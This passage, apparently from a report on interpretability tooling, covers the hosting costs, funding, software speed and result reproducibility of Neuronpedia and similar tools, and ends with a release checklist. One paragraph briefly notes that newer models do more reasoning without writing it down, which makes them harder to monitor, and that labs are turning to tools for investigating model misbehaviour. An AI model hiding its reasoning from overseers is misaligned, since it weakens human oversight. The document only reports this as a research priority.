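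What the tool displays can also increase the computing it needs. To show the Jacobian lens at one layer, the server multiplies the activation by a matrix and then scores every token in the vocabulary. This takes about 2d² + 2dV operations, where d is the length of the activation and V is the size of the vocabulary. The model's own layers take about 24Ld² operations per token, where L is the number of layers. For GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, d = 1,024 and V = 50,257, the lens adds about 17% to the layers' work if it covers one layer and more than 400% if it covers all 24. If the tool tracks only 1,000 chosen words, the server can compute their vectors in advance, and covering all 24 layers adds only about 8%. But readers could then miss any concept that the publisher didn't think to include.

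The rental price is the same whether anyone visits or not. If a GPU rented for $1,170 a month handles 1,000 requests in that time, each request costs $1.17. If it handles 100,000, each costs just over a cent. The operator of a rarely used tool can shut the GPU down and restart it when someone arrives. Loading 54 gigabytes at one gigabyte per second would then take about a minute. A researcher with a planned experiment can tolerate that wait, but casual readers will probably leave.

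### Three ways to publish

Because of these costs, the best design depends on how the tool will be used. The figures below are for running a tool with a single SAE for a 27-billion-parameter model for one year, at the prices assumed above. They leave out the original computation and everyone's working time.

| Design | Continuing cost for one year | What readers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Static files | Under $10 for storage and light traffic | Browse saved results |
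| Own service with live inference | About $14,000 for one GPU | Enter new text and, if the interface allows it, steer |
| Shared platform | Little or nothing for the publisher; the platform pays | Whatever the platform supports for that model |

Static files are by far the cheapest to host, and the cost doesn't depend on the model's size. Anthropic could publish features from Claude 3 Sonnet this way without keeping a copy of the model running for visitors or letting anyone query its internals. Saved examples may be enough for a paper whose main claim is that certain features exist, but not for one about exactly when they fire or what they cause.

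A separate live service makes sense when the method needs an unusual interface and the authors can maintain the service. Otherwise, a shared platform is better, because separate services leave each research group paying for a GPU that sits idle most of the time. A shared platform can use one running copy of a model for SAE features, steering and the Jacobian lens, and it already has accounts, search and permanent links.

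The publisher still has to supply the data in the right format and agree on how to display it. Lin wrote in 2025 that collaborations with researchers didn't scale well, because each one took up the platform's engineering time and required discussion and checking. When Neuronpedia added the data from *AxBench*, for instance, it had to build a way to search for "concepts", which are not SAE features. The platform also decides which models stay online. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin asked users to vote on which models mattered most to them and which to add.

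Sharing also works for researchers who want to write their own experiments and don't need a web page. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) argue that most researchers can't manage the hardware and engineering that experiments on very large models require. They offer NNsight, a programming library for describing what to record or change inside a model, and NDIF, a service that runs those instructions on shared copies of large models. This gives more freedom than a web page with a few controls, but only to people who can program.

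### From a labelling game to a research service

Neuronpedia shows how these costs develop as a tool grows. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI and Neuroscope. It soon became a labelling game, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Lin hoped the players' descriptions would help train a model to explain neurons accurately.

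The first grant was $2,500 from Austin Chen of the grant platform Manifund, who had seen a working version. He estimated that three to four weeks of engineering at that quality would normally cost $10,000 to $20,000. Another funder gave $25,000. A commenter on the request asked why people should name neurons at all if a language model could do it, and Lin answered that GPT-4's explanations weren't very good. That was reasonable in 2023, but it meant that the game would lose much of its value once models got better at the task.

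Lin closed the game in early 2024 and turned the site into a host for research data, on the advice of the researcher Joseph Bloom. Together they uploaded Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small, creating about 295,000 feature pages. Neuronpedia opened its API in March 2024.

By then the grants had run out and Lin was paying the bills personally. Lin asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year.

| Item | Cost for one year | Share of $250,000 |
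|---|---|---|
| Federal, state and local taxes | $90,000 | 36% |
| Servers for inference, databases and similar costs | $36,000–60,000 | 14–24% |
| Contractors and other help | $36,000 | 14% |
| Living costs | $60,000–84,000 | 24–34% |

Lin gave most of these amounts per month. The request is dated "Feb 2023 to Feb 2024", but Lin almost certainly meant February 2024 to February 2025. In the same text, Lin reported that earlier funding had run out by 9 February 2024 and set goals for the following July and October.

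If the taxes count as part of the cost of paying Lin, at least about three-quarters of the money would have paid for people. Even so, the budget probably understates what the work was worth. Lin reported working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design, testing, fundraising and user support. At 70 hours a week, the living costs come to about $16–23 an hour. Chen's estimate implies roughly $130,000 to $350,000 a year for one full-time engineer. Lin called $250,000 close to the minimum and said that $500,000 would be ideal, mainly because it would pay others to take over some of these tasks.

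The server costs were also low because Neuronpedia was running GPT-2 Small, which has only about 124 million parameters, on ordinary processors. Lin wanted to add GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion, but warned that it would need a GPU and that costs would rise very quickly. At November 2025 prices, the whole monthly server budget of $3,000–5,000 would have been enough to rent two to four 80-gigabyte GPUs.

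Anyone planning a new tool should therefore be careful about copying these percentages. Lin later closed the request and described it as "a little outdated", because it no longer reflected Neuronpedia's situation. The request is still useful as a budget for one engineer who hosts stored pages and a very small model.

### The growth in load

When Lin made Neuronpedia's code public in March 2025, the site had data for 11 models. By October 2026, it listed 40 on its home page, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its stored data seems to have grown much less, from over 4 terabytes to over 5. But the newer figure may be out of date, because pages for all 64 million features in Gemma Scope 2, at 67 kilobytes each, would alone take up more than 4 terabytes.

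Live inference is a better guide to the cost. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin reported that Neuronpedia was running more than 20 models for uses such as steering, attribution graphs and NLAs. If each of 20 models needed its own 80-gigabyte GPU, the rent would be about $23,000 a month, or $280,000 a year, which is more than the entire 2024 request. The real bill could be lower, since small models can share a GPU and a large customer may get a discount, or higher, since some models need more than one GPU. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it needs two 80-gigabyte GPUs, which rent for about $2,300 a month. The Assistant Axis demonstration runs this model twice for each message, so it takes about twice as much computing as an ordinary chat.

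Compared with 2024, servers have therefore probably become a larger part of the total, but there is no public budget that would confirm this.

### Who pays

The grants with published amounts cover only part of Neuronpedia's costs. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported work on risks from advanced technology, agreed to fund Neuronpedia after Lin's 2024 request, but Lin's update doesn't include the amount. In late 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) listed $133,000 for general support of Decode Research, about half the annual budget Lin had requested. The recipient was Ashgro, a charity that accepts money on behalf of projects. Using a charity may have lowered the tax bill, since a grant for servers that goes to a charity isn't one person's income.

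Manifund also lists $6,800 for SAELens and other Decode projects. With the first two grants, the total is $167,300 over several years, less than the budget Lin proposed for one year. Most of the money probably came from grants whose amounts are not public.

Those funders have changed. In March 2025, Lin thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment team. By October 2026, the home page also listed Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and Manifund, but no longer mentioned OpenAI or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Decode doesn't appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). That announcement lists most but not all of the round's recommendations and doesn't name the applicants, so Decode may not have applied.

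EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces the end of another early supporter and directs applicants to a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund will concentrate on technical AI safety and governance, and its money will be "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". That sounds better suited to building a new tool than to paying an existing tool's server bills for a fifth year. A project like Neuronpedia needs money for both, and an operator who finds money only for new features will have more to maintain each year.

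Anthropic supports Neuronpedia and benefits directly from it, since Neuronpedia hosts the public demonstrations for several of Anthropic's papers. This is a sensible way to pay for the demonstrations, but it also means that a lab's priorities can influence which methods get a good public interface.

Small teams can lose important skills when one person leaves. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Neel Nanda explained a decision to fund the application in full. He praised Lin's engineering but was sorry that Curt Tigges, the main member with a research background, was leaving Decode. David Chanin's interest in joining was a large part of the case for the grant, because he had published research on feature absorption and could supply research expertise. A researcher can spot a display that might mislead users, which a good engineer may miss.

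Even a tool without servers takes time to maintain. TransformerLens is a software library for studying the internals of language models that users run on their own machines. Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026) lists a $90,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for one person to maintain the library and make large changes to it. At that rate, Nanda's $6,800 would pay for about four weeks of work. A research group that runs its own demonstration and spends one day in ten on it should add about $9,000 a year to the cost of the GPU.

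### Limiting requests

An operator with a fixed number of GPUs has to stop a few heavy users from taking all the capacity. For NLAs, Lin and Chanin set a default limit of 120 requests an hour per user, with up to 16 tokens in each, or 1,920 tokens an hour. A visitor exploring one conversation will hardly notice the limit, but a researcher who wants explanations for 1,000 replies of 200 tokens each would need about 104 hours. Neuronpedia invites researchers to email for a higher limit. They can also download the NLA, which Anthropic has made public, and run it on a rented GPU.

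Many requests don't need a GPU. Lin and Chanin ask users not to fetch features from the API one at a time, because the same data is available as bulk downloads. Collecting a whole SAE this way could take 262,144 requests to the server. The API returns errors when a program makes too many requests, which can interrupt a long experiment. Downloads are better for both the tool's operators and researchers who need only the stored examples and labels.

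Donations cover some of the one-off computing. The cloud company Modal donated the computing power to train SAEs for two Qwen 3.5 models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Using SAEs that outside contributors have already trained also saves computing, but each one adds to the platform's continuing costs because someone has to make its pages and may have to keep another model online.

### Faster software

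In August 2026, Neuronpedia released interp-engine, the software that now runs its live tools. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that it runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash at more than 40 times the rate of the standard Transformers library. In a side-by-side run of the Jacobian lens on the same model, it finished about seven times faster with the same output.

The speed, which saves GPU time, comes mostly from vLLM, an open-source program that companies use to serve language models to many people at once. vLLM achieves this partly by processing requests from different users together. Ordinary vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, but Lin's software can read and change activations at 34 kinds of location. The locations have the same names in every model, so Neuronpedia doesn't have to write special code for each model it adds.

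Other tools have made similar gains. *vLLM-Lens*, an add-on for vLLM, ran 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single GPU in its developers' tests, though the developers expected a planned version of NNsight to close the gap. They describe their tool as less flexible than NNsight or TransformerLens. This may not matter much for a public website, where visitors choose from a fixed set of operations, but a researcher developing a new method may prefer slower software that is easier to change.

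A 40-fold increase in speed saves a site money when the site is busy enough to need several GPUs for the same model, because it can then handle the same traffic with fewer. On a quieter site, the 27-billion-parameter model still needs an 80-gigabyte GPU for the whole month, even if it answers each request sooner. Lin says that Neuronpedia used the extra capacity to raise its request limits, host larger models and accept longer texts.

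The fastest settings can require more memory. Interp-engine includes a calculator that recommends a GPU for a given model. In Lin's example for Qwen 3.6 27B, the user picks a setting that uses more memory to gain speed. The calculator also estimates how many requests the server can handle at once. A publisher can use the calculator with current rental prices to replace the rough estimate of $1,170 a month.

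Speed saves much more money on one-off jobs, because they keep the GPUs busy from start to finish. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* gives the example of recording a very large model's activations on three billion tokens. This takes about 350 days at 100 tokens a second and about 42 hours at 20,000. If the model occupied 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory at two cents per gigabyte-hour, the rent would fall from about $167,000 to about $830, assuming the faster version ran on the same GPUs.

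Goodfire had to modify SGLang, a program similar to vLLM, to reach such speeds. The features that make these programs fast also make it harder to record activations, so adding a few lines of code wasn't enough. A group that wants to process one small SAE may spend more on an engineer's time than it saves on GPUs, and would do better to use software that someone else has already adapted.

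## Keeping a tool correct and available

Building a public tool on software that someone else has adapted saves work at first, but its maintainers then have to keep up with every change to that software. They also fix bugs that users report, finish uploading data, and decide what to do with pages for methods that researchers have moved on from. Neuronpedia's code repository had 72 open issues in April 2026.

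A neglected tool that still loads but shows a wrong number does more harm than a dead link or an error message, because readers have no reason to doubt the number.

### Identifying a feature exactly

Readers can't check a claim about "feature 14176" without knowing which SAE it belongs to. Neuronpedia's page for a feature with this number in Gemma Scope 2 lists the model as Gemma-3-12B and the SAE as 24-gemmascope-2-res-16k, but that short name doesn't include the SAE's sparsity. A separate configuration line gives the sparsity and confirms that the model is the pretrained version. A complete reference to the feature contains the following.

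| Part of the reference | Value for this feature | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 12B, pretrained | A reader may test the instruction-tuned version |
| Place in the model | Residual stream after layer 24 | The release covers every layer, and several places in each |
| SAE | Gemma Scope 2, about 16,000 features, medium sparsity | The same number means something else in another SAE |
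| Feature number | 14176 | The reader has to guess from the label |
| Corpus | Uncopyrighted Pile, 392,802 passages of 256 tokens | Examples and density may not match |
| Label | "funding and budget allocation", by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | The page has a second label |

Confusing the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the model is especially easy to miss. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google made the SAEs for the instruction-tuned models by further training the SAEs for the pretrained ones. Feature 14176 may therefore have a similar but not identical meaning in both.

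Pages from the same release can use different corpora. This page uses about 101 million tokens of general text, whereas Neuronpedia's page for a feature of the instruction-tuned 27B model uses chatbot conversations. A difference in density between the two features could therefore come entirely from the text.

The second label, which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote at a visitor's request, describes mentions of grants for charitable or project-based programmes. This is much narrower than "funding and budget allocation". One of the tokens the feature promotes is "expenditures", which fits the broader label better. An author who relies on a label should quote it and name the model that wrote it, since visitors can add other labels later.

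It is sensible to save a copy of the page and check that nothing is missing from it. One text copy of this page shows "No Known Activations" beside a density of 1.620%. That density corresponds to about 1.6 million firings, so the examples probably hadn't loaded when someone saved the copy.

The reference should also include the software that ran the model and the exact revision of the model and SAE files, even though the page doesn't give them. The revision matters because publishers can replace files without changing their names.

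### Getting the same activations from different software

Neuronpedia has changed its software more than once. Its setup guide uses TransformerLens's names for models, but by January 2026 the site ran several models, including Gemma 3, on NNsight (Chanin and colleagues announced the change). In August it introduced interp-engine. A visitor who tested the same sentence on feature 14176 in the spring and again in the autumn may therefore have used two different programs.

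Two programs that run the same model should give the same result, but they don't always. Before version 3.0, TransformerLens rebuilt every model inside its own code so that researchers could use the same commands for all of them. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), the library's main maintainer, calls any difference between these copies and the originals "a latent source of bugs".

TransformerLens' *Releases* page documents one such bug. Version 2.8.1 corrected a setting called the rotary base for the Llama 3.1 models. These models represent a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the vectors that attention heads compare. At position p, the model rotates pair i through the angle

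p × base^(−2i/d)

where d is the length of the vector. For the pair halfway along, this is p/√base. If two tokens are 100 positions apart, their angles differ by 1 radian with a base of 10,000 but by only 0.14 with a base of 500,000. A wrong base therefore changes how strongly tokens attend to each other, and with it the activations in later layers, but the program reports no error.

A change to a tool's defaults can also change results, even when the calculations are correct. In version 2.11, TransformerLens stopped adding a special start token to text for Qwen models by default. Later tokens can attend to a start token, so the same sentence can produce different activations before and after the update.

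Other differences are deliberate. By default, the older TransformerLens loader adjusted a model's weights to make the model easier to analyse without changing its predictions. One adjustment subtracts the average from what each layer adds to the residual stream. In models such as GPT-2, this doesn't affect the predictions because the next normalisation step subtracts the average anyway.

Subtracting the average from a model's activations can change when an SAE feature fires, even if the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 2). Their average is 2, so the adjusted activations are (1, −1, 0). A feature that adds the first and third numbers and fires when the total is above 2 gets 5 from the original activations and 1 from the adjusted ones, so it fires only on the original. TransformerLens used to make this adjustment when loading a model, but it now keeps the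 original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. Anyone who publishes an SAE trained with the older loader should tell users to turn that mode on.

Even a tool that runs the original model code can break when that code changes. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes how version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Layers in Qwen and Llama models had returned their activations inside a tuple, but now returned them directly. Code that took the tuple's first item had been getting the activations for every prompt in a batch, but after the update it could get only those for the first prompt. A researcher who steered eight prompts at once might then have changed only one, making the average effect look about an eighth of its real size.

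Dumas's library, nnterp, gives NNsight users the same commands for every model and caught this problem on the day of the update. Whenever a user loads a model, it checks that

- the activations have the expected shape;
- each token's attention weights add up to 1;
- changing an activation changes the output;
- skipping layers has the expected effect.

These checks are quick, and nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* page explains how to run them on versions of the software that the developers haven't tested. But Dumas describes them as sanity checks rather than guarantees, and they couldn't be relied on to catch the rotary bug, since attention weights add up to 1 even when they are wrong.

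Catching wrong numbers requires comparing a tool's output with another program's. Lin compared interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of other interpretability software and the Transformers library. The comparison exposed several incorrect outputs in other programs, which Neuronpedia helped fix. Lin didn't name the programs or describe the errors in the announcement, so researchers can't tell from it whether their earlier results are affected. The validation scripts are public, and anyone can rerun them on a particular model.

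Agreement between programs is stronger evidence that they are correct when they don't share code. NNsight and TransformerLens 3.0 both run Hugging Face's version of a model, so both would reproduce a mistake in it. Programs can also agree on the next word while their activations differ, as with the adjusted weights, so the comparison has to cover the activations that the SAE reads.

A small research group can catch errors in its own tool by saving perhaps 20 sentences with their correct activations and recomputing the activations after every update. The comparison should allow for rounding, because Neuronpedia's guide suggests running models in a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. An SAE's threshold can turn a tiny difference into a large one. If the threshold is 5.00, one program may compute 5.01 and report it, while another computes 4.99 and reports 0. Comparing the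 values before the threshold is applied avoids this false alarm.

### Unfinished pages and older methods

Model files are often ready before the web pages that describe them. In late January 2026, Neuronpedia was still uploading pages and labels for Gemma Scope 2. Chanin and colleagues expected to finish by 14 February and promised to announce it in the next newsletter. Neuronpedia's list of posts dates that newsletter to 21 April, so anyone relying on it had to wait 12 weeks to learn whether a missing page was late or would never appear.

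A short status line for each SAE would solve most of this problem. It could give the date, the number of features, and how many have pages and labels. Researchers could then avoid drawing conclusions from a search of an incomplete set.

Finished pages also age as methods improve. In October 2026, three months after the Jacobian lens appeared, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced an improved version called the J++ lens. Some of the token positions that go into the original lens's average are very noisy. The new method sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a matrix Jₖ for each cluster, and combines them:

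J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₙJₙ

Training sets the weights w, which mostly discard clusters that give poor results. The method also calculates derivatives by a different rule and filters out some misleading words. In the researchers' tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

The new lens is still one matrix per layer, so a website can switch to it by replacing a file. An old link may then show different words from those a paper reported, so the site should keep both versions of the lens and show which one produced each result.

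Changes in research priorities are harder to plan for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. By the time Gemma Scope 2 was released, the team behind it had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, by breaking the model into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output.

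SAE browsers and attribution graphs came out of the older programme. The change of focus doesn't make the existing pages wrong, but it may leave them covering only older models. If the large labs train fewer transcoders, for example, outside groups will have to train them or Neuronpedia's graph page will fall behind. The labs will probably spend more of their time on tools that help monitor current models or investigate their misbehaviour.

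Deleting the older data would still be a mistake, because researchers sometimes return to methods they had abandoned, such as studying individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers have misread examples like the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. That example comes from *Zoom In*, an earlier paper that Cammarata helped write. If the hypothesis holds up, old collections of neuron data, including Microscope's, will become more useful again.

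A tool's usefulness depends on what its publishers saved. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic label for when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron has this effect only when its activation is negative, so a browser that kept only the most positive activations would have discarded the relevant passages. Publishers should also save examples of negative activations, where they occur.

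### Depending on one operator

Neuronpedia's users depended entirely on its operators until March 2025, when its code was released. A research group can now run its own copy, public or private, with its own models and data. It can also replace parts of the site, for instance by connecting the web pages to a different inference server (the program that runs the model), as long as the new server accepts the same requests.

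Neuronpedia's team put most major changes on hold for two months to reorganise and document the code before open-sourcing it, according to Lin. Until then, the database structure had been changing significantly from week to week, which would have kept breaking other people's copies. Lin said the team would be more cautious about such changes from then on, so open-sourcing also constrains later development.

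By April 2026, people had made 98 copies of the repository on GitHub. These protect the code but not the data, since the repository is 24 megabytes and the public data takes up terabytes. A new installation starts with an empty database, and its owner has to download the data for each SAE separately, which can take up to an hour. According to Neuronpedia's setup guide, an interrupted download can't resume, and the software doesn't check whether the data is complete. Anyone making a backup should therefore count the features after each download.

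A self-run copy also still depends on some outside services. To search labels by meaning, so that "cat" also finds "feline", the site uses an OpenAI model to turn the query into a list of numbers, then compares it with the lists stored for the labels. Without an OpenAI key, the search returns nothing. If OpenAI withdrew that model, the operator would have to convert every label again with another one, because lists from different models aren't comparable. An ordinary word search would be a useful fallback.

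Other functions still depend on the central service. Links in published papers lead to Neuronpedia's own address, so a private copy can't serve them. According to the April guide, researchers who wanted to add data to the public collection should email Neuronpedia. The instructions for loading SAEs that aren't on SAELens's list were still unwritten. The organisation that runs Neuronpedia also develops SAELens, so users could lose support for both if it ran out of money.

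A project can survive losing its main maintainer more easily if someone else already understands the code. The main maintainer of TransformerLens had to step back before version 3.0 was finished. Larson, who had been contributing since the previous autumn, took over in February 2026 and released the new version in April with the former maintainer's help.

### A release checklist

Authors can prevent most of these problems when they publish a tool, while they still have the files and remember how they made them.

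1. Deposit the SAEs, transcoders or lenses on a public platform such as Hugging Face, and record the exact revision of the model they belong to. Put a second copy in a research archive such as Zenodo, which gives each version a permanent identifier.
2. Deposit the data behind the pages as ordinary files. Include the passages, activations, histograms and labels, with the model and method that produced each label.
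3. Publish the code that built the pages, with the version of every library and the settings used to load the model.
4. Add the test sentences, their correct activations and an acceptable margin of error.
5. Save attribution graphs in a documented format. Neuronpedia publishes formal descriptions of its graph and feature files, to use alongside its validator.
6. Choose a licence for everything. A permissive one such as MIT, which Neuronpedia uses, lets others repair and rehost the code. A Creative Commons Attribution licence suits labels and measurements. Neither can give away rights that belong to someone else, so check the terms of the model and the corpus too.
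7. State who maintains the tool, until when, and which parts are unfinished. Give at least one other person access to the accounts and the web address.
8. Turn the website off and ask a colleague to work from the deposited files alone. The colleague should be able to open the page for every feature in the paper, compute a feature's activation on a new sentence, and repeat the main steering experiment.

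A paper can still be checked if its tool loses accounts, search and shared links. If the model is closed, outsiders can't do the last two parts of the test in item 8 even while the website is running. The authors should then deposit the full results of their experiments, including those that failed, because nobody else will be able to produce them later.
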